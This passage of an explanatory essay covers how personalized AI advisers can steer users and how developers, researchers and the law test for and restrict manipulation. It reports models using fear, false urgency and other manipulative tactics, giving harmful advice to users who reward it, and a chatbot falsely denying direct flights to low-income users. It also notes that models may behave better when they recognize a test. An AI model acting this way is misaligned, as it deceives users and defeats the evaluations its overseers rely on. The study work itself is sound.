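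### Steering by emphasis

The main objection to this design comes from the stock-ranking experiment, in which personalized arguments changed more people's rankings even though the AI's recommendation and evidence stayed the same. Rahman and colleagues had another AI model check the transcripts without telling it which version each participant had talked to. According to this check, the AI covered about the same amount of evidence with and without a profile and always argued for its assigned ranking.

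An adviser could do the same with frost. It could write, "There is a 30% chance of frost, so run the sprinklers. You still owe the bank for this orchard." Or it could write, "There is a 30% chance of frost, so run the sprinklers, although most nights like this one have no frost." Both messages give the same figure and recommendation, but the first will probably get more growers to run the sprinklers.

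Keeping the user model from changing the conclusion still limits the damage. The AI's rankings in the experiment were arbitrary, but if the recommendation comes from an honest calculation, emphasis can only push people towards what is best on the facts they have given. That can still hurt someone who has left out a relevant fact, such as a grower who has not said that he cares less than most about losing his crop. When a choice depends on taste or values, there may be no correct conclusion to hold fixed.

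Telling people that advice is personalized may not stop it from influencing them. Participants in the experiment had already noticed the personalization. On a 7-point scale, they rated how tailored the advice was at 5.57 when the AI had their profile and 3.39 when it did not. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies in which AI still influenced people who knew that it had written a message, that the message was personalized, or that the AI was biased.

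The adviser could also show the standard version alongside the personalized one, so that people can see which reasons come from their profile. Rahman and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. This comparison would help only people who read both versions, and Kornowicz found that people made only superficial use of evidence they had to click on. The adviser might do better to show the standard version first and ask for a provisional choice.

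The same researchers suggest showing people in advance how the same evidence can support different rankings, but they did not test this idea either.

The calculator could also set how strongly the adviser recommends something. Running the sprinklers saves the grower 1,000 on average when the chance of frost is 30%, but only 100 when it is 21%. If every message had to state the saving, the adviser would find it harder to make the 21% night sound urgent. An AI under the same rule would have had to tell investors that the three companies were about equally attractive. It is not known whether people would take such a statement into account.

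### Showing people their profile

People could also inspect the user model themselves. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a system that displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. Each estimate has a confidence level and updates as the person types. To produce the estimates, they created 13,900 artificial conversations with users of different kinds and trained simple classifiers to recognize each kind from the chatbot's internal activity.

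A user who sees a mistake can correct it. If he sets his gender to male, the software shifts the chatbot's internal activity in the direction associated with male users, and the chatbot rewrites its answer. The researchers tested these controls on 30 questions for each of the four attributes. They asked GPT-4 to match pairs of answers to the settings that produced them, and it matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions.

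Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Participants rated their wish to see the estimates at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to control them at 6.0, although five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred. Most participants were students or researchers, so other people may have less interest in a dashboard.

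The display was useful even when it showed incorrect information about the user. One man discovered that the chatbot was recommending dresses because it had classified him as a woman. A woman got better answers after she set her gender to male, and this lowered her trust in the chatbot.

Ten participants associated their trust in the chatbot with the accuracy of its user model, but accuracy is a poor test of an adviser. The company that rents out frost equipment also wants an accurate picture of the grower, and he would help it by correcting its mistakes. Correcting a profile improves what the adviser knows without limiting how it uses that knowledge, so people also need a way to switch the profile off.

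A dashboard can also show only what its designers thought to look for. TalkTuner would show the grower the chatbot's estimate that he was a middle-aged man with a college degree, but not its prediction that he would act on hearing that his neighbour was protecting. That prediction is far more useful for steering him.

A written profile, such as the "financial memories" that ChatGPT users can save, is easier to read and edit. But deleting a line from it may change little if the chatbot can infer the same fact from the conversation.

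### Asking the same question as different people

A single user can't easily tell whether the adviser would have given someone else the same advice. A tester can find out by asking the same question under different profiles. The tester must first decide which facts about a person may change which parts of the answer. For example, a grower's cost of protecting a crop may change the recommendation, but no fact about the grower may change the weather forecast.

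Suppose that the chance of frost is 30%, that both growers' orchards lie in the same hollow, and that an adviser gives these answers:

| Who asks | Stated chance of frost | Recommendation | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grower, whose protection costs 2,000 | 30% | Protect | Pass |
| His neighbour, whose protection costs 4,000 | 30% | Do not protect | Pass: his threshold is 40% |
| The grower, described as anxious | 15% | Do not protect | Fail: his mood has changed the forecast |
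| The neighbour, described as wealthy | 30% | Protect | Fail: this costs him an extra 1,000 on average |
| The grower, described as believing in smoky fires | 30% | Protect, with no mention of fires | Fail: he needs to hear that fires don't work |

A test that only compared the stated chances would catch the third answer and miss the last two, but requiring identical recommendations would wrongly fail the adviser for treating the two growers differently. Omissions also have to be judged case by case, because an adviser may reasonably skip the warning about fires with a grower who already knows they don't work.

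Chen and colleagues found examples of such failures by changing a chatbot's estimate of the user. When they asked about getting to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. It could reasonably have recommended a cheaper connecting flight, but the user's income doesn't affect which flights exist. In the user study, a man asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he changed the same setting.

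Some differences in advice are harder to judge. A grower who would be ruined by losing his crop may sensibly protect it when the chance of frost is only 15%. If the adviser recommends protection to growers in debt and not to others, it may be allowing for their greater need for safety, or it may have learned that worried people buy more. To tell which, the tester would have to ask growers how much risk they can bear and check whether the recommendations follow their answers.

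Testers can also miss the users who would be given harmful advice. In the simulations of training on user feedback, models learned to give such advice to the 2% of users who would reward it. A tester who draws 50 profiles at random from such a population has a 36% chance of including none of those users. With 200 profiles the chance falls to about 2%, but the larger sample helps only if the profiles contain the cues the model responds to. It is therefore better to write some profiles deliberately for people who are lonely, dependent or easily frightened.

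Even a perfect set of profiles would not reveal steering that affects everyone equally. The equipment company could send every grower in the district the same warnings, and Li and Yin's biased explanations needed no information about individual readers.

### Testing for manipulation

Developers can look for that kind of steering by measuring whether a system uses manipulative tactics and whether it changes people's minds. Google has published the most detailed tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level of harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

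Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people. Some talked with a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro had more effect than the cards on most measures but did not come close to the level at which Google would raise an alert. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far the two models changed people's opinions or behaviour.

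In a larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The model argued for a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement. In one version it was told to use manipulative tactics, and in another it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

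In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% without them. Yet on most measures the model was about equally effective with and without the instructions. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it attacked outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

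Results also varied with the subject and the country. The AI had the most effect on investments and the least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes a test on one subject in one country may therefore still manipulate people elsewhere or on other subjects.

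These tests do not cleanly separate manipulation from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of effectiveness includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. Counting tactics, on the other hand, can miss manipulation. A fuel merchant who tells the grower the true chance of frost but keeps quiet about the fires uses none of the eight tactics. Akbulut and colleagues also leave highly personalized manipulation to future work, so their results show little about what a detailed user model would add.

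Other developers test for related problems. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates dangerous capabilities related to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. OpenAI does test whether its models encourage teenagers to rely on them emotionally, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on this than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

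Anthropic tests how its models respond to prompts about users' wellbeing, and reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as earlier models. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* describes a study of real use, in which Anthropic used an automated tool to search nearly 1.5 million conversations with Claude for any that could make people's beliefs less accurate, shift their judgements away from their own values, or lead them to act against those values.

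This approach can find problems that no tester thought of, but a conversation doesn't show what the person did afterwards. To tell whether Claude has led someone away from what they value, the tool also has to work out what that is, so it needs a user model of its own and faces the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Simulated users make testing cheaper. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. But models may behave differently with simulated users than with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its own alignment tests can show.

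### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers techniques that work below the level of awareness, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the practice distorts people's behaviour and, as Akbulut and colleagues note, causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, which are not legally binding, exclude lawful persuasion.

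The ban requires significant harm, so it leaves out many cases. Telling "60%" to the man who halves risks is deceptive, but it saves him money. The merchant who gets a grower to light useless fires costs the grower an extra 1,000 a night on average, which a court might not consider significant. If an AI system did the same to 10,000 growers, they would lose a total of 10 million a night. Akbulut and colleagues note that small individual harms may add up, and give this as one reason to measure effects too small for the ban to cover.

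The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the risk of harmful manipulation before anyone is harmed. Its description of such manipulation includes using personalized targeting to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the Code, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If developers find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and reassess it until it is acceptable.

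These requirements apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers can use the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The frost equipment rental company would not have to carry out such an assessment if it built its adviser on another company's model. The ban in Article 5 would still apply to it, because that ban covers businesses that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. But the company's warnings would probably be legal, since they deceive nobody and leave the growers no worse off than if they had heard nothing.
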